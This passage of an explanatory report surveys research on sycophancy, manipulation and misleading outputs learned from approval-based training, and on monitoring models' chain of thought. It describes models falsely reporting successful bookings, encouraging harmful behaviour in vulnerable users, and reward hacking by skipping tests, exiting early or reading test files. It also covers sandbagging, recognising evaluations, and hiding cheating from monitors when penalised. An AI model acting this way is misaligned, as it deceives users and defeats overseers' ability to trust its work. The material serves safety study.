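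These results support much of the argument: the judgements contain an error, reward models reproduce it, and optimisation can exploit it. They give less evidence of how strong the effect is. Most responses that match a user's views may also be correct, and Sharma and colleagues conclude only that preference judgements are likely part of the cause.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Developers can also train on feedback from ordinary users, such as clicks on the thumbs-up button in a chat application. This feedback is free, and developers can use it to learn what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested where such training could lead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an openly available model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the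 users in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky choices and politics.

In the booking conversations, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or questioned whether the user should travel at all. In the conversations about personal problems, users wanted support for things such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage such behaviour. The model had already been through safety training and at first almost always behaved well in these conversations, but it picked up the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

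The researchers then made the feedback more realistic by making only some users in the personal conversations tend to reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users had this tendency, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no such user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

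Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in safety training data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some cases, but in the booking conversations the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and more often talked users out of travelling, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

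A model that behaves differently with gullible users comes closer to intentional manipulation than a robot hand does. When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's well-being, and it quite often showed willingness to manipulate users for their supposed benefit. But the researchers had not trained it on such reasoning, and they caution that the text may not reflect how it reached its answers.

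The experiments show that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that it usually does. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and wrote the simulated users' reactions into the instructions, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They ran no trials with real people, partly because exposing people to such advice would raise ethical problems. They also point out that paid evaluators have an advantage over users, because a model usually has no information about the individual evaluator and can exploit only weaknesses that evaluators share.

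### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Some evidence comes from a real product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to an earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

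The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. That fits the argument well. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that tests before release missed the problem, and that some human testers felt the model was slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial had responded well. The trial measured much the same thing that training had rewarded, so it was a poor way to check whether the reward was wrong.

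This is a single case, and the explanation comes from the company that made the mistake. The fault was also obvious enough that users complained within days, so the case supports the claim that training on approval can make a model worse more strongly than the claim that it can make a model's faults hard to see.

### People judging work before and after RLHF

To study faults that people miss, researchers need human evaluators to judge work whose correctness the researchers already know. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge outputs on two tasks from models before and after RLHF, without telling them which model had written each one.

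The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. One version of the training used a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments. Another used a general reward model trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users pick the better of two responses.

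The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check a program. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with people's judgements (correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.63).

For the questions, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer and could read the passage. For the programs, 10 students with experience in Python had ten minutes and could run the code on tests of their own. They earned more for correct judgements. The share of correct outputs barely changed with training, but people's judgements changed a great deal:

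| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the first reward and by 18.3 on APPS. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because evaluators used the full three minutes for answers from both models, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when checking the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model was trained.

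Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but people found the trained model's more convincing. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model also contradicted itself less often when it argued for a wrong answer.

The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators, who had ten minutes, relied on tests instead of reading it and often missed the faults. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it looked worse to evaluators because they could easily see where it went wrong.

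The researchers also trained models with a reward for being correct, which for programs meant passing all the tests. Correctness improved, and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward produced the misleading outputs, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The flaws in the training setup

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports major bugs in the experiment's code. Carroll had also worked on the study of simulated users, and he and his colleagues accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They object that the experiment provides little evidence about whether ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead in practice.

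On QuALITY, the reward models scored each argument using only the question, the possible answers and the argument itself. They never saw the passage, so they couldn't tell whether a quotation was real. The appendix to the original paper also lists these inputs without the passage. The model in training saw only about the first 482 tokens of each passage, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and in about 88% of the training examples they lacked enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can learn to sound right even when it has no means of learning which answer is correct.

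They then corrected the version with the general reward. They switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that could take in a whole story, and gave the full text to both the model and the reward model. They also had the model reason before answering and instructed the reward model to distrust unverified quotations. During training, the reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from about 49% to 72%. In the original setup, which they had first reproduced, accuracy had fallen slightly while the reward rose.

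These changes made it hard to tell which flaw mattered most, so the researchers reran the new setup with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from giving the model the full passage, while the new model or the new instructions seem to have been enough to remove the original decline. An effect that disappears after such changes may not carry over to other models.

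Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that real evaluators don't have time to check every answer against a long article, and that training software commonly cuts texts short, even if the largest companies can avoid this. The training included no instructions to deceive, no examples of deception and no explicit reward for it, so they still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended. They acknowledged that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

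The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary training. If a developer wants truthful answers about a text, withholding it from both the model and its judge is a mistake, whether or not the experimenters did so on purpose. Without the text, the model has no honest way to do better, so the experiment can't show what a model does when it could do better through either honest work or persuasion. In the corrected version, both were possible, and the model became more accurate.

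However, the critics did not repeat the human trial, and its result still needs an explanation. The evaluators had the passage that the reward models lacked, yet they approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained. The model had learned to write arguments that convinced a judge without the source, and these also convinced hurried readers who had it. That is a danger for anyone who trains a model on judgements from people who rarely open the sources, but the finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

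The programming result is more credible. According to Chandna and colleagues, the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens on the model's programs could have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, but they did not run a corrected version. A bigger problem is that only ten people judged the programs and the statistical evidence is weak (a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). A developer with 34 good tests would also have no reason to reward only the two easiest. The result applies best to work without such tests, where people check only a few simple cases, as the maintainer of the shop might.

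Persuasive training made judges more accurate in Khan and colleagues' debates, where each debater faced an informed opponent and judges could see which quotations were genuine. Wen and colleagues used human judgements from that research to train one of their reward models, but the language model they trained had no opponent and nobody verified its quotations. The contrast suggests that persuasive training is most dangerous when nobody can challenge the model's claims, though the two studies don't amount to a controlled test.

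### Where giving way begins

A separate question is whether sycophancy originates in training on approval. Early measurements found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 openly available versions of models from five families, taken from different stages of training. These ran from the original text predictor, through imitation of example responses and training on preferences, to the released model.

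They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One kind, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from the text predictors but appeared in every version with later training. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions dropped confident answers as often as uncertain ones. So if a user asks "are you sure it isn't 4.98?" and the model changes its answer, the user can't conclude that the model was uncertain about the first one.

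Later training evidently produces this behaviour, but preference training may not be the only cause. The description implies that the later versions include models that had learned only from example responses. If so, models begin to give way before anyone rewards them for approval. Example conversations in which an assistant politely accepts corrections could teach this habit. A developer who removed every flaw from the reward might then still have a model that gives in too easily.

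We know less about how this affects people who use such models. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy and finds that they don't evaluate how people perceive it. A model that abandons a correct answer may mislead a user who trusts it, but another user may notice that it agrees with everything and stop relying on it.

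## Reading the written reasoning and measuring how much it reveals

A model that has learned to write convincing answers may still mention a shortcut in its chain of thought. How much the shop's maintainer can rely on such remarks depends on why the model writes them and how often it takes shortcuts without mentioning them.

### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the Transformer, in which each layer passes its results only to later layers. After the last layer, the model writes a token, which becomes input for the first layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that writing tokens is the only way for a result from a late layer to reach an earlier one. Suppose a model has 100 layers that can each do one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 1,000 steps, each depending on the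 one before, the model needs at least ten passes through its layers, and only the text it writes can carry the result of one pass to the start of the next.

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from several competing AI companies, conclude that a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough. They add that people can normally understand this text, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. This second claim is less secure, because the architecture forces a model to write something down, but not necessarily in plain English.

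Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to. Special-casing a test takes hardly any working memory, but an agent may still write that it is about to do so. Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely discourages this, since the reward usually depends on the final answer and a remark about cheating doesn't lower it. This habit is useful to a monitor, but it could disappear if training changed, for instance if developers penalised long reasoning or remarks about cheating. Penalising such remarks can teach a model to hide its intent.

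So a harmless-looking chain of thought is better evidence against some kinds of misconduct than others. An agent would probably have to plan in writing to sabotage many files over several days without being noticed, but not to return 4.97 for one particular order. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some serious harms may need little reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with high-stakes work. Even on a hard task, a model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations. New architectures that feed activations back into the model without turning them into text could remove the need to write reasoning down.

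### Hints that models use without mentioning

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentioned what had changed their answers. They added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often made up a false justification for the answer instead of mentioning the hint.

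These results show that a reader can't conclude that a hint had no effect just because the written reasoning doesn't mention it. But reasoning that leaves out a hint isn't necessarily false. A model might try the hinted answer first, find that it fits, and write out that check without saying where the answer came from. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found hints could influence the written steps without being mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

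Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised a different objection in 2025. They argued that in earlier demonstrations of failed monitoring, the models didn't need their chain of thought to reach the answer. A model can take the answer from a hint almost at once, and any text it then writes may be a justification. If the model can't reach the answer without writing, some of its reasoning has to happen in the text, which makes the text much harder to fake. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises this argument.

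Emmons and colleagues supported this with experiments in which they asked models to evade a monitor. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* that the models succeeded only with detailed advice or repeated attempts. The objection is therefore persuasive for tasks like these, where the misconduct itself required reasoning, but many influences on an answer are simpler.

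### Three kinds of test and one score

The hint experiments cover one kind of influence on one kind of question. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a wider set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor (usually another language model) can predict something about a model's behaviour from what it sees. In each test, the researchers have some independent way to find out what the monitor should have predicted:

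| Kind of test | How the researchers know the answer | What a version for the shop could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change the prompt and see whether behaviour changes | Did a note recommending per-item rounding affect the code? |
| Process | Experts list the few ways in which the task can be solved | Which of two possible methods did the agent use to find the bug? |
| Outcome-property | They can measure a property of the result | Does the code special-case the test? |

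Monitorability is a less demanding goal than faithfulness. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text leaves out part of the computation, so it isn't completely faithful, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. Monitoring can fail because the relevant information isn't in the text, or because it is there and the monitor can't interpret it.

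OpenAI scores a monitor with a measure it calls g-mean²:

*score = true positive rate × true negative rate*

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property, such as cheating, that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. For example:

| Monitor | True positive rate | True negative rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most cheating, with some false alarms | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
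| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flags nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Catches little cheating, with no false alarms | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same verdict, which it could do under plain accuracy if cheating were rare. The monitor in the last row scores lower than a coin flip but is still useful, because although it misses most of the cheating, every run it flags does contain cheating.

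Monitors with the same score can also differ in ways that matter in practice. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 of 10,000 runs. The monitor in the first row catches 9 of them and raises 1,998 false alarms. A monitor with rates of 0.72 and 1.00 has the same score but would catch about 7 and raise no false alarms. If people have to investigate every alarm, the second monitor is far better. If the agent can easily try again whenever the monitor flags an action, the first may be the better choice. Korbak and colleagues make a similar point about monitors with many false alarms.

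### Estimating an influence that nobody can observe

In an intervention test, the researchers can't tell which individual answers a hint produced, because the model would have given some of them anyway. They can only compare how often the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint. As Bürger and colleagues explain, this gives a lower limit:

*minimum share of hinted answers due to the hint = (rate with hint − rate without hint) ÷ rate with hint*

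Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 60% with it. Then at least two-thirds of the hinted answers given with the hint are due to it. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in one-third of all the hinted answers given with the hint, its true positive rate is at most 50%. The real rate may be lower, because the hint may also have affected answers that the model could have reached on its own.

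This calculation can give a badly wrong result when the hint has no effect. Suppose the researchers run a problem 30 times in each condition and, by chance, get the hinted answer 5 times without the hint and 8 times with it. The formula implies that the hint caused at least 37.5% of those 8 answers. A monitor that correctly finds no influence would then seem to have missed the hint's effect.

OpenAI's original method kept every problem with an apparent positive effect, including effects that arose by accident. Guan and colleagues found that this had caused a false alarm about monitorability. In a test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation), the average effect of the intervention had fallen towards zero late in a training run, so there was little sandbagging left to detect. The monitorability score also seemed to fall, which could have been misread as a sign that the model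 was learning to hide its reasoning.

Their correction uses 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect, which has to be more than 1.96 times its standard error. It then calculates the score from the other 40%, so a lucky result in the first group can't inflate the effect used in the score. From about training step 600, fewer than 10% of the problems passed, so the researchers no longer report a score for that part of the run.

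In April 2026, OpenAI released the new filter, the code for calculating the score and most of the datasets, but left out some tests that rely on private or restricted data. It also added results to the system cards (reports released with its models) for several earlier models, and said it would include them for future reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remained important to its safety strategy. Other developers can now run many of the same tests, but outsiders may find comparisons harder because some companies provide only a summary of a model's reasoning.

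### What makes a model easier to monitor

In OpenAI's tests, most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little, so the company found no sign that such training was making reasoning much harder to monitor at the scale of late 2025. Two runs offered only limited reassurance, and the company said much larger runs might have a different effect. By September 2026, its own tests showed a decline in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

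Larger models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models did better when they could reason for longer. Extra reasoning helped them more when they could read the monitored model's chain of thought. This is encouraging for using a weaker but trusted model to supervise a stronger one, because the weaker model can make up for some of its disadvantage by reasoning for longer.

A monitor can also get more text to read by asking the model questions after it answers. The researchers kept the original reasoning and answer in the model's input and asked follow-ups such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The follow-ups generally improved monitoring, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly at first, and repeating the question helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor could read only the model's reply to the follow-up, not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI calls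 these results preliminary.

More information can also make a monitor worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of a security simulation for violations by GPT-6 Astra. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the records with violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. The monitor may have accepted a plausible explanation for an action it would otherwise have flagged. AISI also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

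OpenAI hasn't published the number of records in this comparison or explained the difference, so the comparison is weak evidence about monitoring in general. But it is a good reason to test a monitor with and without access to the reasoning instead of assuming that more text helps. A developer could also run both versions and investigate whatever either one flags. In AISI's simulation, doing so would have missed at most 19% of the records with violations, but it would have raised at least as many false alarms as either monitor alone.

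### Paying for monitorability with computation

A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its thinking can happen in activations. OpenAI therefore expected larger models to be harder to monitor than smaller ones of the same ability. To test this, it trained a family of models, varying the computation used in initial training by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared those that scored equally well on standard tests of mathematics, science and programming.

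In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax", a term it had earlier used for the performance given up by not training on the chain of thought.

The following numbers are invented. They use the rule of thumb that the computation for an answer is proportional to a model's parameters (its adjustable weights) times the tokens it writes:

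| Model and effort | Parameters | Tokens per answer | Relative computation | Accuracy | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, brief reasoning | 100 billion | 1,000 | 100 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Small, long reasoning | 10 billion | 25,000 | 250 | 70% | 0.75 |
| Large, longer reasoning | 100 billion | 2,500 | 250 | 74% | 0.55 |

If the developer switches from the large model with brief reasoning to the small one, accuracy stays at 70% but each answer takes 2.5 times as much computation. The large model could have reached 74% with that much computation, so the developer also gives up four points of accuracy. OpenAI also calls this small loss of ability a monitorability tax, so a quoted figure means little unless readers know which alternative the developer had in mind.

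The full burden could be greater than OpenAI's comparison suggests, because the comparison leaves out waiting time. A user may wait longer for 25,000 tokens from a small model than for 1,000 from a large one. The monitor also has 25 times as much to read. That might take more effort than checking the code when the task is fixing a shop's rounding bug, but it could be worthwhile for an agent that can move money or change a company's security settings.

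The size of the tax is uncertain even for these models. OpenAI trained each one only once, and the medium-sized model's monitorability did not fit with the others', possibly by chance. The ability tests also covered subjects close to the models' training data, so a small model that matches a larger one on those tests might fall behind on unfamiliar work. In that case, no amount of extra reasoning would make it a good substitute.

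### Influences that leave no sign

Many tests of monitoring give the model a reason to hide something, such as an instruction to carry out a secret task or a warning that it will lose something if it does too well. But a model may make a biased hiring decision without any such prompting. Duzan and Cooper Stickland compared the two situations by giving seven reasoning models the same irrelevant detail, either mentioning it in passing or telling the model to act on it and conceal that it had done so.

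When the researchers told the models to conceal the influence, the monitor detected it in 60% to 94% of the cases where behaviour changed, because the instruction itself tended to turn up in the reasoning. When they mentioned the detail only in passing, it still changed behaviour, but detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task and 11 points lower in another. On the same score as OpenAI's, where the average across its tests was about 0.7 to 0.8, the results for passing mentions were:

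| Task | Example of an irrelevant detail | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as booking a flight | An airline has drawn criticism for its labour practices | 0.16 |
| Ratings, such as grading an essay | The grader's boss wrote the essay | 0.49 |
| Very hard exam questions | Correct answers in the examples are always in the same position | 0.18 |
| Choosing software for a program | A colleague prefers a different option | 0.81 |

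The monitor was told exactly which detail to look for, so one that had to search for any possible bias would probably do worse. For three of the seven models, though, it was given only summaries of the reasoning, and the full text might have revealed more. The details may not all be irrelevant, since someone who mentions an airline's labour practices while booking a flight may want the model to consider them. The problem for monitoring is that the model's choice changed but its stated reasons often left out the remark.

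A sensible instruction can hide an influence without removing it. When the researchers told models to focus on practical factors in everyday choices, detection of the influence fell from 16% to as low as 5%, but the detail still affected their decisions. A developer who added such an instruction and then read the reasoning could easily and wrongly conclude that it had removed the bias. She would have to compare the models' decisions with and without the detail to check.

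Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tested the argument that reasoning is easier to monitor when a model needs it to reach its choice. They replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. In a shortened example, the airline operated under another company's licence, that company hired a contractor, and the contractor had withheld overtime pay. A model had to work through such a chain in writing before the information could affect its choice. For everyday choices, the monitor detected 51% of the influenced decisions, up from 12%.

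Bürger and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A model may need its chain of thought to solve a task, but not to let one particular factor influence its answer. In a medical diagnosis, for example, it might have to convert laboratory values in writing but then be able to account for the patient's age in a single step. The effect of age might then not appear in the text.

The tests used hard diagnosis problems and openly available models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. They focused on cases where a model answered correctly after reasoning but had less than a 1% chance of doing so without it, so the written reasoning couldn't be a justification for an answer the model already had. In one task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence.

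A doctor may have good reason to consider a patient's sex, so these were not cases of misconduct. But they disprove the rule that necessary reasoning is always informative. Bürger and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, a narrower rule: a monitor should be able to detect an influence if the model needs many consecutive steps devoted mainly to that influence. The rule excludes models trained to hide their reasoning, models that can control its wording well, and illegible reasoning.

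The narrower rule would help the maintainer decide how much to conclude from what she reads. The agent may need several pages to work out where the shop's software rounds its prices, and those pages may be an honest record. But it could decide to special-case the test in a single step, and she can't infer from a long, careful analysis that it would have written that decision down too.

### Tests that models recognise

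A model may also write differently when it suspects it is being tested. In a November 2026 study reported by Exame, OpenAI searched the reasoning of six models for remarks that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, such remarks appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the examined episodes from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures count only suspicions the models wrote down, and they don't show that the models changed their behaviour. But they make it risky to assume that a monitor's test score will carry over to ordinary work.

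If a model seldom cheats in tests, researchers also have few examples from which to estimate how often a monitor would catch it. They can still test monitors on harmless properties, such as which theorem a model used in a proof. OpenAI includes such tests but says it is unclear how well they predict failures in real use. The need for a reliable measure has since become more urgent. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

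## Keeping written reasoning readable during training

Training can make a model harder to monitor even if its architecture and size stay the same. If training rewards or punishes what the model writes in its chain of thought, on purpose or by accident, the model may learn to leave out information a monitor needs. Experiments since 2025 give a fair idea of when this happens, and in October 2026 researchers proposed a way to train models to be easier to monitor.

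### A weaker model reads a stronger one's reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe what they saw while training the company's most advanced reasoning model at the time. In its coding tasks, the model had to add a feature to a program so that all the tests passed. GPT-4o, a much weaker programmer, monitored the model's work for attempts to get round the tests, using simple instructions.

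During the run, the agent found two tricks that worked on almost every task. One ended the program early, before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. Once the researchers knew about the tricks, they could find every instance with a text search and count how many GPT-4o had caught:

| What GPT-4o could see | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both tricks | Share of its flags that were one of the two |
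|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column understates how well both monitors performed, because they were meant to flag any misbehaviour and some of their other flags were real hacks of a different kind.

A text search can now find both tricks with less computation than a language model, so the monitor is most useful for catching tricks nobody has thought of. It flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them. It also caught tricks that worked only on particular tasks, such as reading the expected values out of the test files, the shortcut available to the online shop's agent. The researchers had the impression that the monitor missed few tricks, but they had not searched systematically for ones it missed.

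### Making the monitor's verdict part of the reward

If a monitor can recognise an agent's plan to cheat, a developer might want to punish the agent for such plans. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model on the same kind of task. They told the agent not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test after the agent's edits but failed at least one of the original tests. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the chain of thought.

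One agent was rewarded for passing the tests. It soon learned to cheat and wrote openly about it, and from about halfway through training the monitor caught nearly every case. Another agent was rewarded only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing. It wrote more honest solutions than the first agent throughout training and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's detection rate fell almost to zero. In one example, the agent's chain of thought considers several places a bug might be, and then the agent replaces the failing check with a line that does nothing.

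Training penalizes an agent for writing about cheating, so the agent can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. This agent learned to do some of both. The same selection problem affects all training on an evaluator's approval, and here it affects the text that was supposed to help the evaluator.

The researchers also let each agent attempt a task up to 32 times, until the monitor accepted a solution. Early in training, the penalised agent did better this way, with more honest solutions and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, its accepted solutions began to include far more cheating, while the other agent's did not. A developer who could predict that point could stop training just before it and keep the improvement. Baker and colleagues could identify it because they had chosen tasks where cheating was easy to count, and they doubt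 that developers will have such a count for more complicated work.

The experiment made hacks easy to hide. An agent can remove a test's checks without writing out a plan, and a monitor that could see the agent's actions would probably have noticed. The result is therefore good evidence that a penalty can stop a model from describing its hacks in its written reasoning, but weaker evidence that a penalty can teach a model to carry out complicated sabotage without writing anything down.

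### The improvement a developer gives up

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary for general readers, recommends that developers not put strong pressure on the chain of thought. Following this advice means giving up some performance, because the agent whose chain of thought was penalised did better at its task. Baker and colleagues call this lost improvement a monitorability tax, which is the original meaning of the term.

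Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent attempts 1,000 tasks:

| Agent | Honest solutions | Cheating caught | Cheating missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 400 | 490 | 10 |
| Penalised | 500 | 6 | 294 |

The developer who leaves the reasoning alone gives up 100 honest solutions. In return, she knows about nearly all the cheating and can close the loopholes behind it. OpenAI closed loopholes this way in its real training run, and each time the rate of that kind of cheating dropped sharply. If closing the loopholes raises the number of honest solutions above 500, she loses nothing overall. Baker and colleagues point out a smaller risk, that a developer who closes only the loopholes the monitor detects may leave the agent with the ones the monitor misses.

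Some reasons for putting training pressure on the chain of thought are easier to give up than others. A company that wants to show users reasoning that complies with its usage policies can have another model write a summary and leave the original text alone. It is harder to replace the money saved by shorter reasoning, or a gain in ability that comes only from training on the reasoning.

The result also complicates the case for process evaluation. In Uesato and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, feedback on the steps led to fewer faulty steps. But when Baker and colleagues gave feedback on the reasoning, the reasoning became less informative. An important difference between the tasks is that sound arithmetic helps a model reach the right answer, while a harmless-looking plan doesn't help an agent that gets its reward by cheating.

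### When two rewards conflict

That difference is the core of a framework that researchers proposed in 2026 to explain why some studies had found obfuscation and others had not. They divide the reward into two parts. The output reward depends only on the final output, so it shapes whatever thinking produces that output. The reasoning reward depends only on the text of the chain of thought, so it shapes the words. They then ask, before any training, whether words that score well can describe the thinking that scores well:

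| Relation between the rewards | Definition | Example | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | High-scoring text can't describe the thinking that the output reward calls for | A penalty for mentioning cheating, where cheating passes the tests | Harder |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes that thinking | A reward for writing in capital letters | None |
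| Aligned | Writing high-scoring text leads the model to think in ways that improve the output | A reward for sound steps in a proof | Easier, or none |

An agent rewarded for capital letters can still announce in capitals that it is about to hack the tests.

The researchers tested the predictions by training models with different pairs of rewards. In one task, a model kept track of a series of coin flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. A length penalty that conflicted with the task led the model to use abbreviations that made it unclear what it was tracking. In the other task, the monitor looked for reasoning about planting a backdoor in code. In both tasks, monitorability fell when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned.

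Conflicting rewards were also much harder to train on. Models tend strongly to write down what they are doing, and weak or brief training may not overcome this. That could be why models in some earlier studies did not hide their reasoning even when they had an incentive to.

The framework is most useful for penalties whose effects a developer can predict, such as a limit on length. It is less useful against unknown loopholes. A penalty for mentioning cheating does no harm if the model can't cheat the tests, and a developer who knew that it could would fix them. If she doesn't know, she may classify the rewards as aligned and find out later that they were in conflict. The framework also assumes that the written reasoning is transparent to begin with and helps the model do the task.

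A part of the reward unrelated to monitors can conflict with keeping reasoning readable. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at AISI, told models about loopholes in a coding environment and asked the models not to use them, but they learned to anyway. One training run included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from what the original model would write. The reasoning in that run didn't match the hacking, though it did in a run without the penalty. A plausible explanation is that the original model would seldom write about breaking such a rule, so the penalty discouraged the trained model from writing about it. But this compares two runs, and the difference could have another cause.

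Obfuscation can also spread to new tasks. Small models that learned to leave reward hacking out of their reasoning on some tasks also left it out on tasks they had not trained on.

### Hacks that a model never learns to mention

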